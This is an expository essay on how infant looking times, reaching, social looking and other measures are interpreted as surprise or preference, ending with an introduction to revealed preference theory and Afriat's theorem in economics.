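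Later experiments applied the same logic to more complicated preferences. In *Can infants attribute to an agent a disposition to perform a particular action?*, 13.5-month-olds watched a person slide various objects back and forth. They then saw two new, identical objects, one in a short frame with little room for sliding and the other in a longer frame. Infants looked longer when the person grasped the object in the short frame. The researchers took this to mean that the infants thought she liked sliding things and expected her to choose the object she could slide.

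Infants may also be able to tell how much someone wants something. In a study published in 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues showed 10-month-olds an animated character that would make a greater effort to reach one target than another, for example by jumping over a higher barrier. The infants looked longer when the character, now free to choose, went to the target it had made less effort to reach. If surprise explains the longer look, the infants had inferred the character's preferences from how much effort it would make, much as an economist might.

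Researchers who draw these conclusions must assume both that the infant was surprised and that its expectation came from an idea of what the person wanted. The infant could instead have learned that this hand and this toy go together, without any idea of what the person wanted. Molina, Van de Walle and colleagues (2004), in *The Animate-Inanimate Distinction in Infancy*, point out that simple learned cues could explain infants' reactions to a reaching hand, even though infants do not react the same way to moving objects.

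Even if the infant does think about what the person wants, it faces the same problem as the researcher, because a person who picks a toy bear over a ball may want the bear or may only want to avoid the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) observe that researchers have usually assumed that infants see such a choice as an attempt to get the chosen object.

A person's face can help an infant predict which object she will grasp. Phillips, Wellman and Spelke (2002) had an actor look at one of two objects with pleasure, then grasp either that object or the other. Twelve-month-olds recognised that she would probably grasp the object that had pleased her, but 8-month-olds did not.

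### The same conclusion from opposite results

The hill experiments in which the climber chooses whom to approach belong to this second group. In the 2007 study by Hamlin and colleagues, only the 10-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer, which the researchers read as surprise. Lee and colleagues take the 6-month-olds' equal looking to mean that these infants could not infer the climber's preference, but surprise and dislike could also have produced equal looking by cancelling each other out.

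The researchers had some reason to interpret longer looking as preference at three months and as surprise at ten. The three-month-olds saw two motionless characters, while the ten-month-olds saw an event that could violate an expectation. The two interpretations also support each other. If infants look away from what they dislike, ten-month-olds who disliked seeing the climber join the hinderer should have looked at the meeting for less time, so something else, such as surprise, must have made them look longer.

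An earlier experiment with a similar hill makes this interpretation less certain. Kuhlmeier, Wynn and Bloom (2003), in *Attribution of Dispositional States by 12-Month-Olds*, concluded that infants can use what they saw an agent do in one setting to interpret what it does in another. According to Meristo and Surian, the infants in that experiment looked longer when the climber approached the helper. Researchers have nevertheless drawn the same conclusion from both experiments. Fawcett and Liszkowski (2012), for example, cite them together as evidence that infants find it more consistent for an agent to approach whoever helped it.

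The difference between wooden puppets and animations does not seem to explain the reversal. Lee and colleagues used animations adapted from the 2003 experiment and tested infants of the same age, and their 12-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer, provided the helper had succeeded. Lee and colleagues described this as agreeing with earlier research, including the 2003 experiment, because infants had again looked for different lengths of time at the two approaches, but they did not mention that the difference was in the opposite direction from the 2003 result.

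Hunter and Ames's account does not easily explain the reversal either. The infants in the 2003 experiment had habituated to the helping and hindering, while Lee and colleagues showed theirs only six trials. The infants with less exposure should have been more likely to favour what was familiar or expected, but they looked longer at the supposedly unexpected event. Meristo and Surian suggest that infants in the 2003 experiment may have looked longer at the approach to the helper because no interaction followed it. But none followed in Lee and colleagues' animations either, and in the 2007 study the climber simply settled beside one of the characters.

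Both results can support the same conclusion if b is positive in one experiment and negative in the other. But to know that b was negative in 2003, a researcher would need to know which approach the infants expected, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. If b was positive, the same looking times would imply that infants expected the climber to return to the character that had pushed it downhill. Adults find that expectation strange, so it is easy to overlook, but the looking times don't rule it out.

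Lee and colleagues stated which event they expected infants to look at longer, but they do not mention registering the prediction beforehand. Their second experiment tested 16-month-olds with a helper that tried to push the climber up but slid down with it. Infants looked for an average of 30.94 seconds when the climber approached the hinderer and 13.69 seconds when it approached the failed helper. The researchers concluded that the infants were surprised because they had expected the climber to value good intentions.

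That difference of about 17 seconds is large, but each average comes from only eight infants, whose looking times varied widely within each group. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 32 seconds. Lee and colleagues considered three explanations for why the 12-month-olds showed no such difference after watching a failed helper. Those infants might have cared only about results, formed simple associations between characters that ended up side by side, or struggled to process an intention that conflicted with its outcome.

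To choose between these, the researchers ended both the helping and the hindering videos halfway up the hill, with the two characters together. Infants who relied on results or simple associations should then have looked equally long at the two approaches. Instead, a new group of 12-month-olds looked at the approach to the hinderer for 26.53 seconds and at the approach to the helper for 12.20 seconds.

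This is good evidence against simple explanations based on where the climber ended up. It does not distinguish surprise from alarm at the meeting with the hinderer, because both require infants to tell a helpful character from a harmful one.

### Results that went the wrong way

Fairness experiments include similar reversals. In 2011, Schmidt and Sommerville reported that 15-month-olds looked longer at an unequal division of food than at an equal one, and inferred that the infants expected equal sharing. That year, Geraci and Surian also reported that infants looked longer at a character that approached a fair distributor than at one that approached an unfair distributor.

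The two results are hard to interpret in the same way. If longer looking always means surprise, infants expect people to share equally but also expect others to seek out those who don't. If it always means liking, infants enjoy seeing people share unequally and seeing others seek out fair distributors. Most researchers would more naturally say that infants expect fairness and favour fair people, but that requires reading longer looking as surprise in one experiment and as something else in the other.

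Meristo and Surian faced this problem when they showed 10-month-olds cartoons in which a fair donor gave one strawberry to each of two stars and an unfair donor gave both strawberries to the same star. A third character then hit one of the donors three times. Infants looked for an average of 11.85 seconds after it hit the unfair donor and 6.39 seconds after it hit the fair one.

The researchers acknowledged that this was the opposite of what the violation-of-expectation method predicts. If infants expected the attacker to go for the unfair donor, they should have looked longer when it hit the fair one. A second experiment, in which a hand took a strawberry from one of the donors, gave the same pattern. Infants looked for an average of 17.11 seconds when the hand took from the unfair donor and 7.40 seconds when it took from the fair one. Each average in both experiments came from eight infants.

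After seeing these results, Meristo and Surian suggested that the infants had preferred to watch a coherent ending, in which something bad happened to a character that had behaved badly. But in their 2013 study, infants had looked longer when the unfair donor received a reward, which the researchers took to mean that infants valued the fair donor more. Infants might look longer whenever something good or bad happens to an unfair character.

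To check this, Meristo and Surian ran a third experiment in which a character nudged a cup near one of the donors. Infants looked for 8.81 seconds when the cup was near the unfair donor and 7.76 seconds when it was near the fair one, not a reliable difference. This is only weak evidence against a general interest in unfair characters, because when they compared the nudge directly with the hitting and with the taking, neither comparison reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

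Their 2013 study provides somewhat better evidence. When a screen stopped the rewarding character from seeing how the donors shared, infants no longer spent more time looking at a reward for the unfair donor. If they had a general interest in that donor, they should have looked longer even with the screen. But the researchers accept that infants may still pay special attention when something bad happens to an unfair character.

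Meristo and Surian also link their result to the punishment of unfair people by older children and adults. An infant's longer look could mean that it enjoyed the punishment, that it expected the punishment and liked seeing events make sense, or that it was surprised to see a new character attack anyone for being unfair. Only the first explanation involves anything like a wish for punishment.

Molina and colleagues clearly describe a prediction that failed. They tested whether six-month-olds understand that people normally talk to other people but handle objects. A woman either spoke to something hidden behind a screen or grasped its hat and moved it. Once the infants had habituated, the researchers removed the screen to reveal either another woman or a spotted ball on a stick.

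Infants looked longer at the natural events, although the researchers had assumed they would look longer at the unnatural ones, in which the woman chatted to a ball or moved another woman's head about by her hat. When the woman talked, infants looked for about 57 seconds in total if her listener was a person and 43 if it was a ball. When she grasped the hat, they looked for about 48 seconds if it was on the ball and 38 if it was on the person.

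Molina and colleagues offered two explanations after seeing the results. Infants often prefer natural human behaviour, such as speech with pauses in the right places, so they may have liked the natural scenes more. Alternatively, the scenes may have been so complicated that infants were still taking them in and kept looking at whatever fitted what they had already seen. In the equation, the longer looks come from liking under the first explanation and from a negative b under the second.

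In a follow-up experiment, sixteen infants saw the person and the ball move as before, but a screen hid the woman who was acting on them. These infants showed no reliable preference, so the earlier infants had probably responded to what the woman was doing and not to small differences in how the person and the ball moved.

The researchers also made some analysis choices after seeing how the infants behaved. They dropped the last two test trials because many infants had become fussy, and capped looking time at 60 seconds per trial because some had stared at the screen as if dazed. The observers who prompted these choices did not know which events the infants were watching, and Molina and colleagues report that the cap made little difference to the outcome.

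The reversal hardly affects the researchers' main conclusion that six-month-olds can tell natural actions from unnatural ones, since infants who look reliably longer at either kind must notice a difference. But it matters a great deal for working out what the infants expected or liked. If they had looked longer at the unnatural actions, the researchers could have reported that infants were surprised to see someone talk to a ball, and would have had no reason from the looking times to consider whether the infants simply liked watching it.

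### Could some reversals be chance?

A small experiment can also, by chance, produce a statistically significant result in the opposite direction to the true effect, which statisticians call a "sign error". Suppose that infants really look 2 seconds longer at one event, close to the average that Kunin and colleagues found for unexpected events. Suppose also that the difference between groups has a standard error of about 7 seconds, as it did for Lee and colleagues' 16-month-olds.

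Only about 6 in 100 such experiments would find a significant difference, and roughly one in five of those would find it in the wrong direction. To be significant, the measured difference would have to be about 15 seconds, more than seven times the true one. If journals published mainly the significant results, readers would see large effects in both directions and might try to explain why infants' preferences had changed.

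In *What's in a looking time preference?*, Bergmann, Rabagliati and Tsuji (2019) set out to learn how often this happens. They planned it as a registered report, in which researchers submit their methods for review before they have results. For each topic, they would compare studies that found the more common direction of looking with studies that found the less common one.

Their examples come partly from research on language. After hearing certain words, infants usually listen longer to sentences that contain them, but in some experiments they listen longer to sentences with new words. In experiments on abstract rules, infants usually respond more to sounds that break the rule, but some respond more to sounds that follow it. Hunter and Ames would attribute such switches to age or difficulty, but an earlier review of 168 experiments on picking out words, with 3,774 infants, found no evidence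 that such factors predict them.

Bergmann and colleagues planned to use p-curves to look for sign errors. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and results are usually called significant when it is below 0.05. Significant p-values should cluster near 0 if there is a real effect and be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is none.

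Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams had already examined the p-values from the experiments about rules. Those from studies in which infants favoured new patterns clustered near 0, as they should if the effect is real. Those from studies in which infants favoured familiar patterns did not differ reliably from an even spread. This suggests that the familiarity results may have come from chance and selective publication, although a few weak studies of a real effect could also produce a fairly even spread.

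If the same held across many topics, researchers would have good reason to distrust rare reversals and stop inventing explanations for them. They could be more confident that b has the same sign throughout a topic, though they would still need to separate surprise from liking. Bergmann and colleagues planned to include only topics with at least six significant peer-reviewed results in either direction. Their 2019 manuscript has placeholders instead of conclusions, and they do not appear to have published completed results.

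## Controls and second measures that narrow the reading

Experimenters can't see what an infant is thinking, but they can use a control to test what causes a long look. A control is a second version of an experiment that changes one suspected cause and holds the others fixed, so that experimenters can check whether the long look goes away. If infants stare at one penguin with two cookies because they like lopsided displays, they should stare just as long when the penguins are lifeless toys.

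Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues made this comparison with 40 nine-month-olds. When the penguins danced and cheered for the cookies, infants looked about 9 seconds longer at the unequal division than at the equal one (averages of 23.04 and 14.05 seconds). When the penguins stood motionless on hidden posts, infants looked about 2 seconds less at the unequal division (14.28 and 16.35 seconds).

The gap between those two differences is about 11 seconds. In the looking equation, any liking for lopsided displays should add the same amount in both versions, so subtracting one difference from the other cancels it out. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 seconds, which is wide because only ten infants saw each event.

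### Three controls for the sharing scene

In the control with lifeless penguins, infants see nearly the same picture but have no reason to care about fairness. This control makes it unlikely that infants simply like asymmetry or the sight of two cookies side by side. Boredom with motionless toys is also a poor explanation, because infants watched both kinds of penguin for about equally long before any cookies appeared.

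Infants might still expect similar creatures to have similar numbers of things, regardless of how they got them. A different kind of control tests this by keeping the outcome but removing the action that produced it. The penguins danced and cheered as before, but the cookies were already on their placemats under covers, which the experimenter simply lifted. Infants looked for 14.13 seconds when one penguin had both cookies and 16.77 seconds when each had one. In the comparison group, the experimenter lifted the covers from empty placemats and then handed out the cookies. Those infants looked for 22.61 seconds at the unequal division and 14.56 seconds at the equal one. Seeing one lively penguin with more cookies than the other was not enough to hold infants' attention, so they were probably responding to how the experimenter had handed them out.

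An experimenter who gives both cookies to one penguin also ignores the other, and infants may notice that. A third kind of control removes this sort of side difference. The experimenter placed the cookies on two placemats and then slid one placemat to each penguin, even if it was empty. Infants still looked longer at the unequal division. With four cookies, they looked about equally at 3:1 and 2:2 splits. The researchers had predicted this because they thought infants this young would not notice the less extreme inequality.

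Controls rarely change only one thing. In the control where the experimenter just lifted the covers, she also said nothing, and the scene lasted 26 seconds instead of 42. Exclusions can also affect the result. Across the three experiments with 9-month-olds, the researchers dropped five infants whose looking times were more than three standard deviations from the average. All five had seen an equal division, four of them in versions where the researchers expected infants to look longer at the unequal one. A trial could not end before an infant had looked for 8 seconds, so the five must have looked for unusually long, and dropping those four made the difference larger. The exclusion rule is common, and the observers who timed the looking did not know which event each infant saw, but the true effect may be smaller than the published one.

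None of these controls rules out a dislike of unfair treatment. An infant that disliked seeing someone go without, and stared at things it disliked, would stare when the experimenter gave both cookies to one lively penguin, whether she handed them over singly or on a placemat. It would have no reason to stare at lifeless toys, which can't be treated unfairly, or at cookies that nobody had handed out. Surprise predicts the same pattern. An infant that enjoyed watching one penguin win would also show it.

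If infants look away from what they dislike, as the three-month-olds in the hill experiment seemed to do, dislike would produce the opposite pattern. But in the photograph experiment that Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues discuss, 15-month-olds looked longer at the unfair woman, perhaps out of wariness, while a voice spoke words of praise. When the voice scolded, they looked equally at both women. The infants may have been drawn both to the unfair woman and to whichever woman the words did not suit. Both tendencies would favour the unfair woman during the praise, but they would cancel out during the scolding.

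Comparing cultures gives another reason to doubt that infants react only to the display. Meristo and Zeidler (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, compared 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months from three societies. Swedish infants looked longer at unequal sharing, Samburu infants looked longer at equal sharing, and Kikuyu infants looked equally at both. Meristo and Zeidler concluded that infants learn what to expect from how the people around them share. That is plausible, but infants could also learn what to like from those people.

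### What a second measure can add

To separate liking from surprise, researchers usually need a second measure that responds to them in different proportions. Two of the infants in the earlier table had the same looking times, although one liked unequal sharing by 2 points and was not surprised by it, while the other disliked it by 1 point but was 3 points more surprised by it than by equal sharing. Suppose we now let both infants reach for either the person who shared unequally or the person who shared equally, and that their feelings about the scenes carry over to the people:

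pull towards the unequal sharer = c × (difference in liking) + d × (difference in surprise)

If c is 1 and d is 0, the pull is 2 for the infant that likes unequal sharing and −1 for the infant that dislikes it, so they reach for different people. If c and d are both 1, the pull is 2 for both infants, so reaching doesn't distinguish them. Whether reaching helps therefore depends on whether surprise also makes infants reach.

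In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) look back on the first decade of ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers that has repeated well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once. They recommend combining several kinds of measure. But each measure needs its own linking assumption.

### Turning to an adult

Infants sometimes turn to a parent when something odd happens. In 2007, Walden and colleagues found that 6- and 9-month-olds did this more often when a display of Elmo puppets showed the wrong total after addition or subtraction. Critics of such tasks had argued that the wrong totals were also more familiar, so it was unclear what the infants were responding to.

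Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, designed an experiment to separate surprise from novelty. Twenty 6-month-olds watched videos of a hand placing a toy behind a screen. The screen then dropped to reveal the toy, which was a hedgehog for some infants and a snail for others. Once they had habituated, half saw the hand hide the other toy and the screen drop to reveal it. The other half saw the hand hide the familiar toy, but the screen dropped to reveal the other one. Both groups saw a new toy, but only the second group saw an impossible switch.

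Looking time rose in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. Looks towards the parent rose reliably only in the group that saw the switch, from an average of 0.38 per infant on the last habituation trial to 1.88 on the first test trial. The infants who saw an ordinary new toy averaged 1.1. Infants seemed to look towards their parent more when an expectation was broken, but to look longer at anything new.

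With only ten infants in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in looking time. The groups differed in social looking only on the first of three test trials. The published average of 1.88 looks per infant also does not fit a group of ten, because the total number of looks would have to be a whole number. Fifteen looks among eight infants would give that figure, so the average may leave out two infants.

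Social looking may help to separate surprise from novelty, but it does not separate surprise from alarm or delight. Dunn and Bremner go too far in calling it an unambiguous measure of violated expectation. That reading assumes that infants turn to a parent because something puzzles them, but they might also turn for comfort or to share something they enjoy.

### Exploring the surprising object

If infants look longer because they want to understand what happened, they should also investigate when they get the chance. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, tested this with 110 eleven-month-olds. Some saw an apparently impossible event, such as a toy car rolling through a wall or an object floating in mid-air. Others saw nearly identical events that were possible.

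Infants learned more effectively about objects that had behaved impossibly, and they chose to explore those objects over new ones. They were more likely to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall, apparently to test whether it was solid, and to drop one that had seemed to float, apparently to test whether it would stay up.

Liking a toy car could explain why an infant looks at it for longer or wants to hold it, but it gives the infant no particular reason to bang the car in one case and drop it in the other. Perez and Feigenson (2022) also found that infants no longer favoured the surprising object when they received an explanation for the event, such as a hole in the wall that the car could have passed through. If they had favoured the car because they liked it, the hole should have made little difference.

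Infants also explore more after events that are unlikely but not impossible. Perez and Feigenson describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds saw two boxes of balls in many colours. An experimenter appeared to draw balls at random from each, getting several colours from one box and only one colour from the other. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into the box that had given the unlikely single-colour result.

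Sim and Xu's result is a problem for using reaching as a measure of liking. The infants reached more into the surprising box, although nothing about it was obviously more likeable, so d in the equation for pull is probably not zero, at least for toys and boxes.

### Reaching for the helper

In the 2007 hill experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, most 6- and 10-month-olds reached for the helper. Other infants watched the same characters push an eyeless block that never moved by itself, and they chose the two pushers at equal rates, so a liking for upward movement could not explain the original preference.

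In 2012, Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the helping scene also differed from the hindering scene in that the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top of the hill, as though celebrating. They made their own versions of the scenes and varied when the climber bounced. When it bounced at the top after being pushed up, 10-month-olds preferred the helper. When it bounced at the bottom after being pushed down, they preferred the hinderer. When it bounced both times, they chose at random. On this account, reaching does express liking, but infants like the bouncing rather than the helping.

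Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber in Scarf's version did not seem to be trying to reach the top. The original climber had its eyes fixed on the summit and slowed as it struggled uphill. Scarf's climber had loose pupils that rolled towards the bottom of the hill, and it moved at the same fast speed in both directions. It also kept moving upwards between the helper's pushes, as if it needed no help. Infants who could not tell what the climber wanted would have had little except the bouncing to base their choice on.

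Hamlin then showed the original videos to 24 infants aged 6 to 11 months and Scarf's videos to another 24. In both sets, the climber bounced after the helper pushed it up. If bouncing were enough to make infants prefer the helper, both groups should have preferred it. Twenty of 24 infants reached for the helper after the original videos, but only nine of 24 did after Scarf's. The two sets differed in several ways besides the climber's eyes, and Scarf's helper was always a red triangle, so this comparison alone could not show which difference mattered. In a further experiment, Hamlin varied gaze and bouncing separately and concluded that infants' choices depended on the climber's gaze towards its goal.

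Hamlin's experiments gave a reasonable answer to the bouncing objection, but other laboratories have struggled to find the preference at all. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin. Only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

The largest test came from the fourth ManyBabies project, published as *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 remained after exclusions. About 49 per cent of infants reached for the helper. In a control condition where a lifeless object replaced the climber, about 56 per cent reached for the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

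This makes it hard to treat the 2007 result as established for infants of that age, but it doesn't prove that infants are indifferent to helpers. McMillan and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether the preference is missing, this method fails to reveal it, or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affected the infants.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a successful replication that used a story about a ball and measured how long infants looked at each character. The researchers suggest that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach for one of two characters. They may be right, but looking time cannot separate preference from surprise.

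Even if infants reliably reach for the helper, some might do so because its behaviour surprised them rather than because they like it. Hamlin's looking times make this less likely. During the first few trials, infants who saw the original videos watched for 6.79 seconds after the climber got help and 6.50 seconds after the hinderer pushed it down. If looking time reflects surprise, the two actions surprised them about equally.

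In fairness experiments, infants who expect equal sharing and reach for whatever surprises them should reach for the unfair distributor, while infants who like fair people should reach for the fair one. Geraci and Surian's 16-month-olds chose the fair distributor, which is better evidence of liking than a choice that surprise could also explain. Their 10-month-olds chose at random. They may have had no preference, or they may have liked the fair distributor but been curious about the unfair one, and the two tendencies cancelled out.

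Researchers could try to separate liking from surprise by giving infants an explanation for what they saw, as Perez and Feigenson did. The explanation should weaken infants' reaching if it came from surprise, but not if it came from liking. However, it is not obvious what would explain a helper's behaviour to a ten-month-old.

### Anticipatory gaze, pupils and brain responses

Eye-trackers let researchers record where infants look before an event finishes. The outcome can't have surprised the infants yet, so their gaze may reveal an expectation more directly. Researchers still have to assume that infants look where they expect something to happen, and not just where they want it to happen or where there is most to see.

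Anticipatory gaze and looking time sometimes agree. Stahl and Kibbe, in *Great expectations*, cite a 2016 experiment in which Téglás and Bonatti recorded both. Infants anticipated the most likely path of a hidden object and looked longer when the object took a different one.

At other times the measures seem to contradict each other. The looking times in Woodward's experiment suggested that infants had noticed which toy the hand was reaching for. A multi-laboratory eye-tracking study by Ganglmayer, Paulus and colleagues found that infants anticipated the old path, not the old goal. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) cites this as a reason to doubt looking-time results. Stahl and Kibbe list the eye-tracking study among replications that changed the original materials in crucial ways.

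Both results could be correct, because predicting a reach in time is harder than noticing afterwards that it doesn't fit what came before. But then a long look would not show that the infant had formed an expectation in advance, since the infant might only have struggled to make sense of the event after it happened.

Researchers can also measure pupil size, which infants can't easily control. Pupils tend to widen with excitement or mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, so researchers must match the brightness of the scenes. They must also assume that the excitement comes from surprise and not from pleasure or fear. The third ManyBabies project combines pupil size with looking time and a measure of brain activity to study how infants learn abstract rules.

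Brain responses can show that an infant has detected something unexpected, even when its looking could have other causes. Stahl and Kibbe describe a 2006 study by Berger and colleagues, who showed infants one object disappearing behind a screen and another joining it. When the screen dropped to reveal only one object, the infants looked longer and showed a type of electrical activity at the front of the brain that researchers associate with detecting errors.

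The timing of brain responses can also separate stages of processing that total looking time combines. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* reports that 12-month-olds' brains responded more strongly to expected events at first, and to unexpected ones only later. The early response seemed to reflect attention to something the infants were already prepared for.

In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned 49 adults as they watched videos based on infant experiments. Brain areas that handle basic visual features responded no more to unexpected events than to expected ones. Areas involved in focusing attention on demanding tasks responded more to unexpected events, whether these involved objects or people. An area on the left side of the brain that helps people predict how objects will behave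 responded more to unexpected physical events.

These findings are evidence against a purely visual explanation, at least in adults. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the main analysis planned for their first experiment, but they afterwards identified promising brain areas and tested them in a second, preregistered experiment. Increased activity in attention areas could reflect curiosity or effort as easily as surprise, and infants' brains may work differently.

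### Should researchers abandon the method?

Paulus argues that psychologists who study infants should stop using the violation-of-expectation method. In his view, inferring knowledge from a violated expectation takes many more assumptions than showing that infants can tell stripes from plain grey. The researcher has to assume that a longer look means surprise, and that surprise means the infant knew the rule the event broke. But people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and they can be surprised without staring.

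He also thinks that simpler processes may explain many of the results. Schöner and Thelen built a model that reproduced the rotating-screen findings without any knowledge of objects, using only processes that build up or suppress a response as the infant watches. In the model, small changes to the timing or appearance of the events could greatly change how long infants looked.

Experiments about people often use much more complicated scenes. In Onishi and Baillargeon's 2005 study of whether infants understand false beliefs, a toy watermelon slice could move by itself from one box to another while an actor was absent. The researchers had to assume that infants would think about what the actor believed rather than about the self-propelled watermelon. When Low and Edwards showed adults three scenarios from studies of this kind, the adults found only one plausible.

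Paulus adds that infants don't show many of these supposed abilities in everyday life, and that much older children sometimes fail more active tests of them. Defenders can reply that the other tests are too demanding, but Paulus asks how any result could then count against the looking-time evidence.

Stahl and Kibbe reply that infants also explore surprising objects, turn to their parents and show distinctive brain activity, so the evidence does not rest on looking time alone. They also object that critics invent a different perceptual explanation for each experiment and ignore how well the results fit together. In one of their examples, Kibbe and Leslie (2019) found that 6-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face turned into a ball, or a ball turned into a doll's face. When the face was upside down, infants did not look longer at the change, though the visual difference was just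 as large.

Stahl and Kibbe make the stronger case about physical events. The Kunin meta-analysis found that unexpectedness and visual novelty affect looking separately, and Schöner and Thelen's model does not obviously explain why infants later bang one surprising object and drop another. Abandoning looking-time measures would discard useful evidence about what infants expect objects to do.

Paulus's criticism is stronger for moral and social expectations. Stahl and Kibbe accept that replications on false beliefs and helpful behaviour have produced mixed results. They are right that a replication can fail because it changed something important, but this defence is much more convincing when researchers say beforehand which changes would matter. It also does little to explain why the replication by Schlingloff and colleagues failed, since Hamlin advised them on how to run the experiment.

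The two sides mostly argue about whether infants' looking reflects knowledge or simple perception, and they say little about liking. Stahl and Kibbe describe any difference in how infants respond to expected and unexpected events as evidence of an expectation. By that standard, an infant who enjoyed seeing a box hang in mid-air would count as expecting boxes to fall. Agreement between measures does not always rule out liking, because infants may look longer at a toy they like, touch it more and perhaps learn more about it. Banging, dropping and losing interest after an explanation are more useful measures because liking doesn't predict them.

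| Measure | What it may be sensitive to | What a researcher must assume to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking time | Surprise, liking, alarm, novelty or familiarity | Only one of these differs between the two events |
| Looking towards an adult | Puzzlement, fear or a wish to share something | The infant turns because the event puzzled it |
| Exploring an object | Surprise, curiosity or liking | Liking alone would not produce the same actions |
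| Reaching for a character | Liking, surprise or an attractive movement | Neither surprise nor a stray visual feature draws the infant's hand |
| Anticipatory gaze | Expectation, hope or a habit of following a path | The infant looks where it expects something to happen, and can do so in time |
| Pupil size | Excitement, effort or changes in light | The scenes are equally bright and the excitement is surprise |
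| Brain responses | Error detection, attention or effort | The activity means the same in infants as in the people or tasks used to interpret it |

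## Revealed preference: what choices show and what they leave open

A shopper who buys a loaf of bread gives up everything else that money could have bought. An observer who knows the prices can list what she turned down, so a purchase is more informative than a long look. Economists have spent nearly 90 years working out what purchases show about preferences.

### Two baskets that each beat the other

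In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. Utility is a number for how much a person wants something, much like the reward in a reward function. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that Samuelson was worried because economists' theory of what people buy depended on utility, which most of them at the time thought nobody could measure. He wanted to rebuild that theory from restrictions on purchases, which can be observed.

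The best known of these restrictions is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more, economists say that x is "revealed preferred" to y. The axiom then forbids her to buy y on another day when she could afford x. If p stands for the prices on the day she buys x, and q for the prices on the day she buys y, it reads:

if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

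Here p·x is the total cost of basket x at prices p.

Suppose an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2 on Monday, and a buyer takes 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and he takes 4 apples and 2 loaves. He spends 10 each day, but on either day the other day's basket would have cost him only 8, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other. If he always wants more food, he can't be indifferent between them, because on either day he could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining 2 on more food.

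No fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases, but the buyer may still have good reasons for them. Perhaps he takes a high price as a sign of quality, so he expects better bread on Monday and better apples on Tuesday. Or he may have had guests on one of the days. The test assumes that his preferences stay the same and that a loaf means the same to him on both days.

### From purchases to a utility function

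The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, so it can miss a conflict that involves three. In this invented example, a shopper spends 5 on fruit on each of three trips:

| Trip | Price of an apple, a pear and a plum | Apples, pears and plums bought | Cost of the other two baskets that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | Trip 2's basket: 4; trip 3's basket: 6 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | Trip 3's basket: 4; trip 1's basket: 6 |
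| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | Trip 1's basket: 4; trip 2's basket: 6 |

No two of these purchases conflict, because for any two days, she could have afforded the other day's basket on only one of them. But the first basket is revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such circles of any length. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) states it for a chain of purchases in which the shopper could always have afforded the next basket instead of the one she bought. When she buys the last basket, the first basket must cost at least as much as the last. On the third trip she spent 5 when the first basket cost 4, so she breaks the axiom.

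Samuelson could not derive every prediction of the standard theory from his own restrictions. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker did so using a slightly different rule about chains of choices, the strong axiom. *Revealed Preference*, an encyclopedia entry, treats this result as proof that the revealed-preference and utility approaches are logically equivalent. Although the revealed-preference method was meant to get rid of utility, it showed that consistent shoppers behave exactly as if they were maximizing utility.

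In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of prices and purchases. His method looks for two numbers for each purchase t. The first, U, is the utility of the basket bought. The second, λ, must be positive, and is roughly the utility that one more unit of money would have brought on that occasion. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy:

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices)

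If basket s would have cost more than basket t on the day the shopper bought t, s may be better than t, but only by a limited amount. If s would have cost less, it must be worse, because otherwise she would have bought it and saved money. These conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can quickly check whether any numbers satisfy them all. Afriat's theorem says that such numbers exist exactly when the purchases obey the generalised axiom.

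The buyer with two conflicting baskets can't pass. Each basket would have cost 2 less than the one he bought, so each would need a lower utility than the other. Now suppose another buyer spends 8 a day at the same prices, and takes 4 apples and 2 loaves on Monday and 2 apples and 4 loaves on Tuesday. On each day the other basket would have cost 10, so with both λs set to 1, any utilities within 2 of each other will do. The utility of every other basket is then the lowest of the upper limits that the two purchases place on it. Writing a for apples and b for loaves, three of the functions that fit are:

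| Utility function | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Which basket the buyer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| The smaller of a + 2b + 1 and 2a + b | 9 | 8 | Monday's |
| The smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 1 | 8 | 9 | Tuesday's |

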